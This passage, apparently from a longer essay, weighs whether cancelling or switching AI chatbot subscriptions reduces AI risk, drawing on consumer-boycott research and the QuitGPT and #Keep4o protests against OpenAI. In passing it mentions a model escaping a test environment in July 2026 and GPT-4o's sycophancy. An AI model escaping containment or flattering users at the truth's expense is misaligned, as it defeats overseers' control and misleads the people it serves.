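Switching chatbots is easy but often incomplete, because people who already use several can move a subscription in minutes and keep the old account for free. Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Among the 170 who gave full details of what they used, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months and 53% at least three. Few had changed their main chatbot, and most of those had switched from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who had moved to Claude. The researchers recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, so the general public probably switches less.

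Switching to another AI company reduces risk more than quitting only if an extra dollar for the new company lowers risk overall. It isn't enough for the new company to be more careful than the old one. Suppose every dollar paid to lab A raises risk by some amount, and every dollar paid to lab B raises it by half as much. Moving $240 from A to B then helps, but only half as much as quitting A and paying nobody.

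### The case for paying the safer lab

Some people believe that paying the most careful AI company lowers the risk. If somebody is going to build very capable AI anyway, they argue, that company should be in the lead, where it can set standards that others copy and speak to governments with authority. Its success would also show investors that caution doesn't ruin a business.

Anthropic benefits from this argument most often, and part of its legal structure supports the argument. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the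 vote on most other matters, so buying a few shares would give customers little influence.

The same filing also supports the opposite view, that any payment speeds up the race. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A prospectus has to persuade investors and satisfy lawyers, so it may not show what the managers would do in a crisis. But a customer's fee supports the whole plan, including the work that advances frontier AI faster. A strong competitor may also push less careful labs to move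 faster.

If a user is determined to pay an AI lab, choosing the more careful one seems reasonable. It is much harder to argue that paying that lab is better than paying none, since that depends on how rival labs and governments react to the lab's success.

Choosing the more careful lab requires a way to compare labs. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of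 far more capable systems.

These grades are a reason to choose one of the top three companies over the rest, but almost no reason to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. They also depend heavily on what companies publish and tell the Institute. A lab with good practices could score badly because it publishes little. Excellent documents also don't guarantee that a lab will keep a model inside its test environment, and OpenAI received its C+ seven months before it disclosed the escape of July 2026.

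Few users seem to choose a chatbot for its safety. Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine possible reasons for choosing one, such as answer quality, speed, design and price. Large-scale safety wasn't on the list, so the survey didn't measure how many people care about it. The closest item was the chatbot's content policy, which is what attracted people to xAI's Grok. In open-ended answers, the two most common frustrations were content filtering and false answers. A lab that followed these customers' wishes might loosen its filters.

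Recent sales also follow model quality. The *Journal* partly blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and one early tester recommended an Anthropic model instead for coding. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. Changes like these would easily hide the loss of customers who left over safety without joining a public campaign such as QuitGPT.

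### Donating to make up for a subscription

Another proposal is to keep the subscription and also donate to AI safety work. Safety charities have far less money than the labs, so the donation could do far more good than the subscription fee does harm.

Suppose that foundations and private donors together spend $500 million a year on AI safety. A gift of $240 would be about one part in 2 million of that, while the subscription is one part in 208 million of OpenAI's revenue, so the gift is about a hundred times larger as a share. If effects are roughly proportional to these shares, the gift does more good than the subscription does harm, as long as doubling the safety budget would do at least a hundredth as much good as doubling OpenAI's revenue would do harm.

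The donation might do less than that. Large foundations have usually funded the most promising projects already, so a small donor's money could go to work that they turned down. Some safety groups need skilled researchers more than cash, so $240 may not help them much. The subscription fee may also do more harm than the money alone would, because it helps to convince investors that people will pay for AI. But on the earlier figures, the extra investment was only $96 per subscriber, far too little to reverse a hundredfold advantage. The result depends far more on the quality of the safety work.

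Some people object to this kind of bargain on principle, comparing it to eating factory-farmed meat because it saves time for animal charity work. The comparison has a weakness, since the animals that the meat-eater pays for suffer even if the charity rescues others. A subscription adds a tiny amount to a risk that everyone shares, and a good enough donation reduces that risk by more. If both estimates are right, nobody is worse off than if the user had done neither.

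The larger problem is that the donation, even if it is an excellent idea, doesn't justify the subscription fee, because a person can donate without subscribing. On these assumptions, someone who cancels Plus and gives $240 to safety work does better than someone who gives $240 and keeps paying OpenAI. If the person who cancels also donates the saved fee, they can give $480 and spend no more than the subscriber does.

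What the user gets from a subscription has to justify the fee. A self-employed bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour and saves four hours a month with ChatGPT Plus gains $1,440 worth of time a year for $240. If the bookkeeper gives part of the $1,200 difference to effective safety work, and wouldn't have given it otherwise, keeping the subscription could well lower the risk on balance. Someone who uses Plus mainly to make funny pictures would lose very little by cancelling and would have $240 to give.

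## When consumer boycotts have changed companies

Even a million cancellations would take little from OpenAI's revenue, but companies have changed policies during boycotts that barely touched their sales.

A boycott can put pressure on a company in two ways, which *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) calls market disruption and mediated disruption. Market disruption happens when customers stop buying and revenue falls. Mediated disruption happens when journalists report the boycott, and the accusation behind it can then damage the company's reputation among investors, regulators and job applicants who may never have bought its products.

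The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, targeted Heinz's reputation when it boycotted the company over dolphins that died in the nets of its Star-Kist tuna fleet. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) recounts that the group's director didn't claim the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. The group planned to brand Heinz, which marketed itself as health-conscious and caring, a mass killer of dolphins. In 1990, Heinz announced that Star-Kist would stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins.

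### How often companies give in

Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, collected data on boycotts of publicly traded US companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In one version of the data, 53 of 144 targets (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Drawing on several studies, King wrote more cautiously in a 2011 paper that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some sort of concession.

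Some of these concessions were easy for the company to make. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses, which was a much smaller demand than redesigning a car would have been.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that press coverage made companies more likely to concede to a boycott, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently fallen. In an interview for Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that media attention matters more than the number of consumers who take part, and that a typical boycott has little effect on sales. People are slow to change their shopping habits, and the protesters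 may not have been customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably bought little chicken before the boycott.

For the 2011 paper, King measured how investors reacted to 133 boycotts with 189 targets. Over the two days after a boycott began, a target's share price fell on average 0.46% below the level expected from its past performance and the wider market. That would be $460 million for a company worth $100 billion, although ordinary trading often moves a share price by more. Investors hardly reacted to a single further news report, but each earlier article added about 0.6 percentage points to the fall on the next day of coverage.

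Few boycotts got that far. In the six months after the announcement, the average target received only 0.59 further articles, and none received more than six. Boycotts run by large organisations got over ten times as much of this later coverage as those run by informal groups. Celebrity support roughly quadrupled it, and street demonstrations also increased it. Reporters paid more attention when the target was a big company or one that business people admired. Companies with large cash reserves lost less of their share value, so a boycott may put less financial pressure on a lab with more than $100 billion in reserve.

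A company can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for education, from 221 boycott targets. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before the boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the new releases mentioned the boycott. Other press releases didn't increase. A lab under pressure over a dangerous model could similarly announce a grant for AI in schools without making the model any less dangerous.

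### Bud Light and Goya

The 2023 boycott of Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, is the clearest recent case of customers leaving. Conservative commentators called for it in April, after the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer on social media. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) studied the purchases of 150,000 households. Bud Light sales were about 28% below the level of previous years in the first three months, and 32% below in the last quarter of 2023.

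Bud Light drinkers could switch easily because other light beers taste similar and are sold on the same shelf. Of the loyal customers who moved most of their spending to another brand, 38% went to Coors and 23% to Miller. People who drank with friends were more likely to stop buying Bud Light than people who drank alone, perhaps because others could see what they chose. Shops then gave the brand less space and bars removed its taps, which probably explains why sales in Democratic counties, which had fallen less at first, kept falling.

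In *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), the economist Aljoscha Janssen followed 585 households that regularly bought Bud Light. They cut their purchases of it by 34–37% and replaced about half of the lost volume with other beer. Their total alcohol purchases fell by 5.5–7.5%.

Bud Light still hasn't recovered from its boycott. Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that it will sell 12.7 million barrels in the US this year, almost 20% fewer than in 2024. The boycott can't explain the whole decline, because Americans are drinking less beer due to health concerns and weight-loss drugs, among other reasons, as Ryan (2026) notes in *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues*. AB InBev has also kept some of the business because it owns Michelob Ultra, which overtook Bud Light by volume. Similarly,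 OpenAI would lose less from a user who left ChatGPT for another company's app if that app was built on OpenAI's models.

The boycotters' gains are harder to identify. MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* argues that this wasn't really a boycott, because nobody listed demands the company could meet to end it. The brewer put the managers responsible for the campaign on leave and tried to calm the critics, but neither step brought the customers back, and the second also annoyed LGBTQ advocates. The boycott may have influenced other companies more, since Liaukonyte and colleagues report that many marketing departments became afraid of provoking something similar.

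In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, Bob Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott of the company, which sells Latin American groceries, and Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", urging people to buy more. Within two weeks, sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, as Axios reports in *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), but the increase had gone by the end of the third week.

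In heavily Democratic counties, the researchers found a modest boycott effect that lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Goya's most valuable customers, Latinos, didn't cut back. One of the researchers told MPR News, in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), that the effect was strongest for products such as beans, which many brands sell, and weaker for Goya's adobo seasoning. Unanue refused to apologise, and the company had no financial reason to make him.

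### Uber, WhatsApp and Facebook

The #DeleteUber campaign won a concession in five days. On 28 January 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy airport for an hour to protest against Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. Uber announced that it had switched off its higher peak prices there, and many people thought it was trying to profit from the strike. They were already angry that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, sat on Trump's economic advisory council. Critics told users to delete the app and demanded that Kalanick leave the council.

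In the filing for its 2019 share offering, Uber told investors that hundreds of thousands of consumers had stopped using its platform within days. Lyft offered almost the same service, often with the same drivers. Kalanick left the council on 2 February, but Uber's own staff had also been pressing for this, so customers were not the only cause. The campaign changed the company's decision but did not affect the travel ban, which had angered people most.

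In January 2021, WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access. Many feared that Facebook would get more of their data, and wanted WhatsApp to drop the change. WhatsApp replied that the new terms concerned messages to businesses and that private chats remained encrypted. Users had no organised campaign behind them, but in the week after the announcement, people downloaded the rival app Signal 8.8 million times, up from 246,000 the week before, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by the BBC.

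WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May and later dropped its threat to restrict people who didn't accept the new terms, but it kept the terms. Signal's 8.8 million downloads equaled about 0.4% of WhatsApp's two billion users, and many of the people who installed Signal must have kept WhatsApp too, because a messaging app is useful only if one's friends are on it. Chatbot users don't have this problem, because they can switch without persuading anyone else to.

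Facebook's users paid no subscription fees that they could withhold, so in June 2020 civil rights groups including the NAACP and the Anti-Defamation League asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, made ten recommendations, including independent audits of hate speech and a senior executive with civil rights expertise. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever and Verizon.

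Facebook's shares fell by 8% on the day Unilever joined, but recovered within two weeks. Its revenue in the quarter that included the boycott was 22% higher than a year earlier, because most of its advertising income came from millions of businesses that took no part. The advertisers had also promised to stay away for only a month, so Facebook could wait for them to come back. It did meet part of the campaign's demands. It agreed to an outside audit of some of its controls, began to label posts that broke its rules but that it kept up as newsworthy, and hired a vice-president for civil rights.

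### Nestlé and the use of formal rules

The first phase of the boycott of Nestlé over infant formula lasted seven years. Health workers in poor countries had seen babies fall ill because their mothers mixed the powder with dirty water, or used too little of it to save money. Critics accused Nestlé of using advertising, free samples and saleswomen dressed as nurses in maternity wards to encourage these mothers to give up breastfeeding. In July 1977, the Infant Formula Action Coalition, a group in Minneapolis, began the boycott to make the company stop these practices.

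Nestlé didn't sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so American supporters gave up its coffee and chocolate, which were easy to replace. Churches and unions joined, and the campaign spread to other countries. The organisers also lobbied governments and helped bring about a US Senate hearing in 1978. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against.

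The code made the boycott much easier to run because its rules were easy to check. A company can claim that it has already met a demand to "stop harming babies", but a nurse in any hospital can see whether it is giving samples to mothers. In 1982, Nestlé set up a commission under the former US senator Edmund Muskie to investigate complaints against it. In 1984, Nestlé settled the last four points in dispute, which included gifts to health workers and hazard warnings on labels, and the organisers called off the boycott.

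Campaigners restarted the Nestlé boycott in 1988 because, they said, the company was still flooding hospitals with free formula. They could notice this only because a network of groups had kept monitoring Nestlé after the settlement. Hashtag campaigns seldom leave behind a group that can do this. The international code on marketing formula also covered every manufacturer, so Nestlé's rivals couldn't openly adopt the practices it had promised to give up. But the code became binding only where governments wrote it into law, and the dispute over compliance has continued.

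### Conditions that recur

Each of these six campaigns had one main target and heavy press coverage. They differed in what they asked for, how easily people could switch and how long the pressure lasted.

| Target | Demand | Substitute | Duration | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bud Light | None that was clear | Very easy | Years | Put managers on leave |
| Goya | An apology | Easy for some products | Weeks | Nothing |
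| Uber | Leave Trump's council | Easy | Days | Left the council |
| WhatsApp | Drop the new terms | Easy to install, hard to rely on | Weeks | Delayed the terms |
| Facebook | Ten recommendations | Hard for many advertisers | One month, planned in advance | Adopted a few |
| Nestlé | Stop named sales practices | Easy | Seven years at first | Agreed to follow a code |

A boycott's success seems to depend more on whether it makes a specific demand than on how much business the company loses. Bud Light's owner lost far more business than Uber appears to have lost, but it had no obvious way to end the boycott, while Kalanick needed only to resign from a council. "Take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to tell whether an AI lab has done it. A lab could meet the demand "Let outside experts test each new model before release, and publish what they find", and everyone else could see whether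 it had.

How long a boycott lasts matters more when its demand would be expensive for the company to meet. Attention to the Goya dispute rose and fell within two or three weeks, which a company can usually survive. Pressure lasts longer if businesses join in. When Danish brands faced a boycott after a newspaper in Denmark printed cartoons of the prophet Muhammad, their share of one market fell from 18% to about 8% and stayed there, according to tutor2u. The research behind that finding emphasizes the role of big retailers. Chatbots aren't sold in shops, but employers could play a similar role by removing one from their list of approved software.

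Choosing one target makes it easier for people to remember what to avoid and for journalists to tell the story. UT News' *The emerging downside of consumer boycotts* (2017) reports that a single campaign against businesses linked to Trump named more than 50 companies in about 200 days. Six large newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts from 1990 to 2007. When many companies are boycotted at once, each has less to fear, and King has suggested that they might do better to wait until media attention fades.

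A boycott grows more easily when customers have an easy substitute, but in AI the substitute is another lab, which then gets their money. This hardly affects a campaign to change one lab's policy, but it greatly weakens a campaign to reduce frontier AI overall. Boycotting every lab would avoid the problem, but far fewer people would join because they would have to give up chatbots completely.

### The boycotts that nobody studies

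These cases are famous partly because the boycotts had an effect. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* says that most boycotts fail, often before they are large enough to trouble the company. Few researchers look for the small campaigns that failed.

King's samples are much broader than a list of famous cases, but they leave out every boycott that no major newspaper mentioned. Suppose activists call for 1,000 boycotts, the national press covers 100 of them, and 25 of those win a concession. A researcher working from newspapers would report a success rate of 25%. If none of the other 900 won anything, the true rate would be 2.5%. A user deciding whether to join a new boycott of a lab should expect a much lower chance of success than King reports, unless the campaign is already in the news.

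There is also some bias in the other direction, because a company that privately gives in to a threat never appears in the data if nobody needs to announce the boycott. The data also don't show what would have happened without a boycott. A shocking, easily proven accusation will attract reporters, and it may also embarrass managers into acting even if every customer stays. Press coverage would then correlate with concessions partly because both depend on the strength of the accusation.

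People's own accounts are also weak evidence of what they did. King says in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that consumers have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will". King's team checked purchase records and found that people who said they were boycotting a company bought about as much from it as everyone else. A count of people who say they have cancelled a chatbot subscription could be just as misleading, and only the lab can check it against billing records.

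## What happened when ChatGPT users protested

OpenAI has twice changed course within days of a protest by ChatGPT users. In August 2025, it brought back an old model it had just withdrawn. In March 2026, while a boycott campaign called QuitGPT was spreading, it added limits on surveillance to a contract with the US military.

### How QuitGPT started

QuitGPT began in February 2026 over politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund that supports Donald Trump, and the US immigration agency ICE was using a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT, according to the technology site Futurism. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, said the donation finally made him join.

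The organisers explain their aims in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political funds, and the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They will end the boycott only when OpenAI has verifiably met these demands. They say one of their first Instagram posts got 20 million views.

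Donations to such funds appear in public filings, so outsiders can check fairly easily whether that demand is met. It is much harder for them to find out what the military does with a model on a classified network. Neither demand concerns how OpenAI trains, tests or contains its models.

### The Pentagon agreement

QuitGPT already claimed 1.2 million supporters when a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic gave it a second reason to protest. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions. Farrant (2026) reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose their targets without human oversight. The talks collapsed on 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours Sam Altman announced that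 OpenAI had its own agreement to run models on the department's classified network.

OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. The military could use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that these limits were stronger than Anthropic's earlier ones because the models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would be involved.

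Critics quickly found a gap in the surveillance clause. US agencies can legally buy people's data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that an agency could buy huge quantities of this data and analyse it with AI, which might amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

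### What the app figures show

On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before. Many headlines reported this 295% rise, which comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the research firm Sensor Tower. The figure is the increase in daily uninstalls, so it doesn't mean that a large share of users left. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise would make it about four in 1,000. Sensor Tower didn't publish how many users uninstall the app on a normal day.

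From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times the level of the previous month. Some people who deleted the app may have kept paying for a while, since deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription.

The app's daily users in the US fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. But Lee puts daily use only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend lull. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on Monday. Anger was easier to see in the reviews, where ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star ratings on 2 March alone.

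Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store that Saturday, with ChatGPT just behind it, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Claude had ranked 124th a month earlier. By Lee's figures, it had already climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the talks collapsed, so the protest can explain only the rest of its rise.

Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday. These customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing a government demand, which could encourage it to refuse again. But the added revenue was probably small compared with the $200 million that Anthropic had at stake. About 830,000 people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to bring in that much. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

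### Whether users caused the amendment

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new contract language. It bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it extends the ban to personal data the government buys. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the department's other intelligence agencies couldn't use its services without a new agreement.

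Departing customers may have forced OpenAI to act, and the timing fits, but they were only one of several groups putting pressure on the company that weekend. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the changes followed a "widespread backlash" but doesn't mention cancellations.

OpenAI's staff also put pressure on the company, and researchers who can leave for a rival are much harder to replace than subscribers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in a public post that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people saw it. In a memo to employees, which he then shared with the public, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

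The content of the amendment also suggests that experts influenced it more than boycotters did. It closed the gap Jain had described, and Anthropic had reportedly asked for a similar guarantee in its own talks, while QuitGPT's statement on the deal was about "killer robots and mass surveillance" in general. QuitGPT had planned its rally at OpenAI's headquarters for 3 March, the day after the amendment.

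Another reason for the quick result is that the Pentagon gave up little, at least by its own account. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department had no plans to spy on Americans with ChatGPT, it lost nothing by agreeing not to.

The boycott probably made the problem more urgent for OpenAI, while lawyers and civil-liberties groups identified what to fix. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Altman would have acted as fast if no customers had left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credits protests by both users and employees, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a more precise explanation.

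### What the new wording is worth

Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new terms "a significant improvement" on surveillance but pointed out that they did nothing about autonomous weapons. Others doubted that the terms would restrain surveillance much.

The EFF's main objection is to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". US intelligence agencies collect many Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and the government has long called this collection incidental. A contract that bans only intentional surveillance may therefore still allow such programmes. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the same problem. The worry has a precedent from 2013, when a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper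 answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly", a few months before leaked documents showed that it did.

OpenAI hasn't released the whole contract, so outsiders can't check how its clauses fit together. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Department of Justice, who said that only publication could settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the promise about the NSA. Carson co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances, so he isn't a neutral critic. But when another user pressed Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, for the wording, she replied that she wasn't obliged to share it.

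The amendment therefore partly addressed one demand of QuitGPT's supporters. It left the original clause on autonomous weapons unchanged and did not cover political donations.

### How much money was involved

By early March, QuitGPT's total had reached 2.5 million people, counting anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. A visitor to the campaign's website noticed that only one of the several boxes to tick was "I cancelled my subscription". The total appeared to include everyone who had ticked any box.

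ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time and 50 million individual subscribers, or one subscriber for every 18 users. If QuitGPT's 2.5 million supporters were typical, about 140,000 of them were subscribers, and at $20 a month their fees came to $33 million a year. They may have been keener users than average, which would raise the figure, but many had only shared a post. An estimate of $600 million for OpenAI's loss is far too high, because it assumes that all 2.5 million were paying and stayed away for a year.

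The organisers' own estimate is close to this. By the time of the Psst.org interview, they counted 4.5 million participants but claimed to have directly caused only just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org hadn't verified either number, and its introduction to the interview wrongly credits the campaign with four million cancellations. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported in March that the campaign's website claimed 1.5 million, which is hard to reconcile with what the organisers said later.

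At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, about 0.1% of its current revenue. The organisers also say they reduced the company's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a drop. The organisers presumably got the figure by multiplying the lost fees by about 31.

At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter has collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers value at more than $1 million a year. Losing the contract would cost OpenAI about as much as 4,200 individual subscribers giving up ChatGPT Plus.

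### Whether the effect lasted

Sensor Tower's figures on the protest stop on 3 March. OpenAI's later totals show no lasting damage. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and September, and the number of paying users also rose sharply. Many of the people who left may have come back, but even if all 200,000 cancellations were permanent, growth this large would hide them.

The campaign lasted longer than most online protests. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led movement that was still gaining attention in June, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Organisers were active at several universities and were setting up clubs in Minnesota high schools. A group that stays active after the initial anger fades can check whether a company keeps its promises, as the Nestlé campaigners did, although in this case the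 contract is secret.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The earlier protest came from people who wanted to keep using ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, the model they had used for over a year. Thousands complained within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day, Altman promised that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again. They got it back within days, but free users did not.

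Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied the protest in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read each post and marked its themes.

About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who used the model in a creative business, called its sudden removal "a huge blow".

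Lai then tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to talk about rights. A computer search identified posts that mentioned lost choice and posts that mentioned users' rights, consent or say in the company's decisions. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and expressions of grief and betrayal.

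Lai concludes from this that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 52% represents 16 posts. The two measures are also close in meaning, because someone who complains that a company forced a change on them is already partly claiming a right to choose. Lai treats the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

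The posts came from only 381 accounts, in one language, on one platform, over nine days. People also exaggerate in public. The study describes the protesters well, but it can't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users agreed with them, or why OpenAI gave in.

Lai does offer a convincing explanation of why these users complained instead of leaving. Economists and political scientists call abandoning a product "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". A user who believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o couldn't move it to Claude, and the only way to get the model back was to persuade OpenAI. Few of the posts mentioned switching.

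OpenAI could satisfy the protesters cheaply. The model already existed, so the company only had to put it back in the model menu and pay to run it. Limiting it to subscribers also gave the most devoted free users a reason to start paying.

The concession lasted six months. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed protest, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was several hundred thousand people, many of them deeply attached to it.

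### What the two protests won

| | #Keep4o | QuitGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main demands | Bring back GPT-4o | Stop political donations, refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Method | Public complaint | Cancelling, uninstalling and publicity |
| Time until OpenAI gave way | About a day | Three days after the Pentagon deal |
| What OpenAI conceded | GPT-4o for paying users | New wording on surveillance |
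| What happened later | OpenAI retired the model | The boycott went on |

Both concessions were quick and cheap. Holding back a finished model for three months while outsiders test it would cost OpenAI far more than adding two clauses to a contract. The speed of these two reversals is therefore weak evidence of how the company would respond to a more expensive demand.

Neither concession was aimed at catastrophic risk. Mass surveillance is a serious threat to civil liberties, but banning it doesn't make a model less able to help build a biological weapon or escape from a test environment. The amendment didn't change the rules on autonomous weapons, which are more relevant to frontier AI risk because they affect how much authority an AI system has where mistakes can kill people.

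The #Keep4o concession may even have done some harm. GPT-4o was known for sycophancy, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of the truth. Its fans described this behaviour as warmth and support without judgement. On its website, QuitGPT accuses ChatGPT of enabling mental-health crises "through sycophancy and dependence". A lab that tried to please both groups would have to make its chatbot both more and less agreeable.

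### Bregman's case for one target

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, one of QuitGPT's best-known supporters, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the version of this argument he published on LinkedIn. Bregman's model is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which took on one bus company in one city instead of all of American segregation. He says a campaign should pick a target that is both symbolically powerful and vulnerable.

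Bregman thought OpenAI was a good target for a boycott because its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, it was spending $3 for every $1 it earned, and its investors were watching subscriber numbers closely. Users could also switch to another chatbot in ten seconds at almost no cost. In VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), Bregman also praises Anthropic for having "proved they had principles" in its dispute with the Pentagon.

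One forum commenter objected that a single example doesn't establish a rule, and that Bregman gave no evidence that the Montgomery boycott ended segregation on the buses. This is a fair criticism. The city gave way after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in a separate lawsuit. Most of the bus company's passengers had been Black, so the boycott took away most of its customers, whereas QuitGPT's 200,000 cancellations came to about 0.4% of ChatGPT's individual subscribers.

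OpenAI also soon looked less fragile, because it announced its $122 billion funding round within weeks of Bregman's post. Still, a company that wants to sell shares has reason to care about its reputation even when it has plenty of cash, and the narrow design clearly helped QuitGPT recruit. QuitGPT suggests some smaller, more private services, but it also lists Claude and Gemini, so some of the money only moves to other labs.

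### Marcus's call to boycott them all

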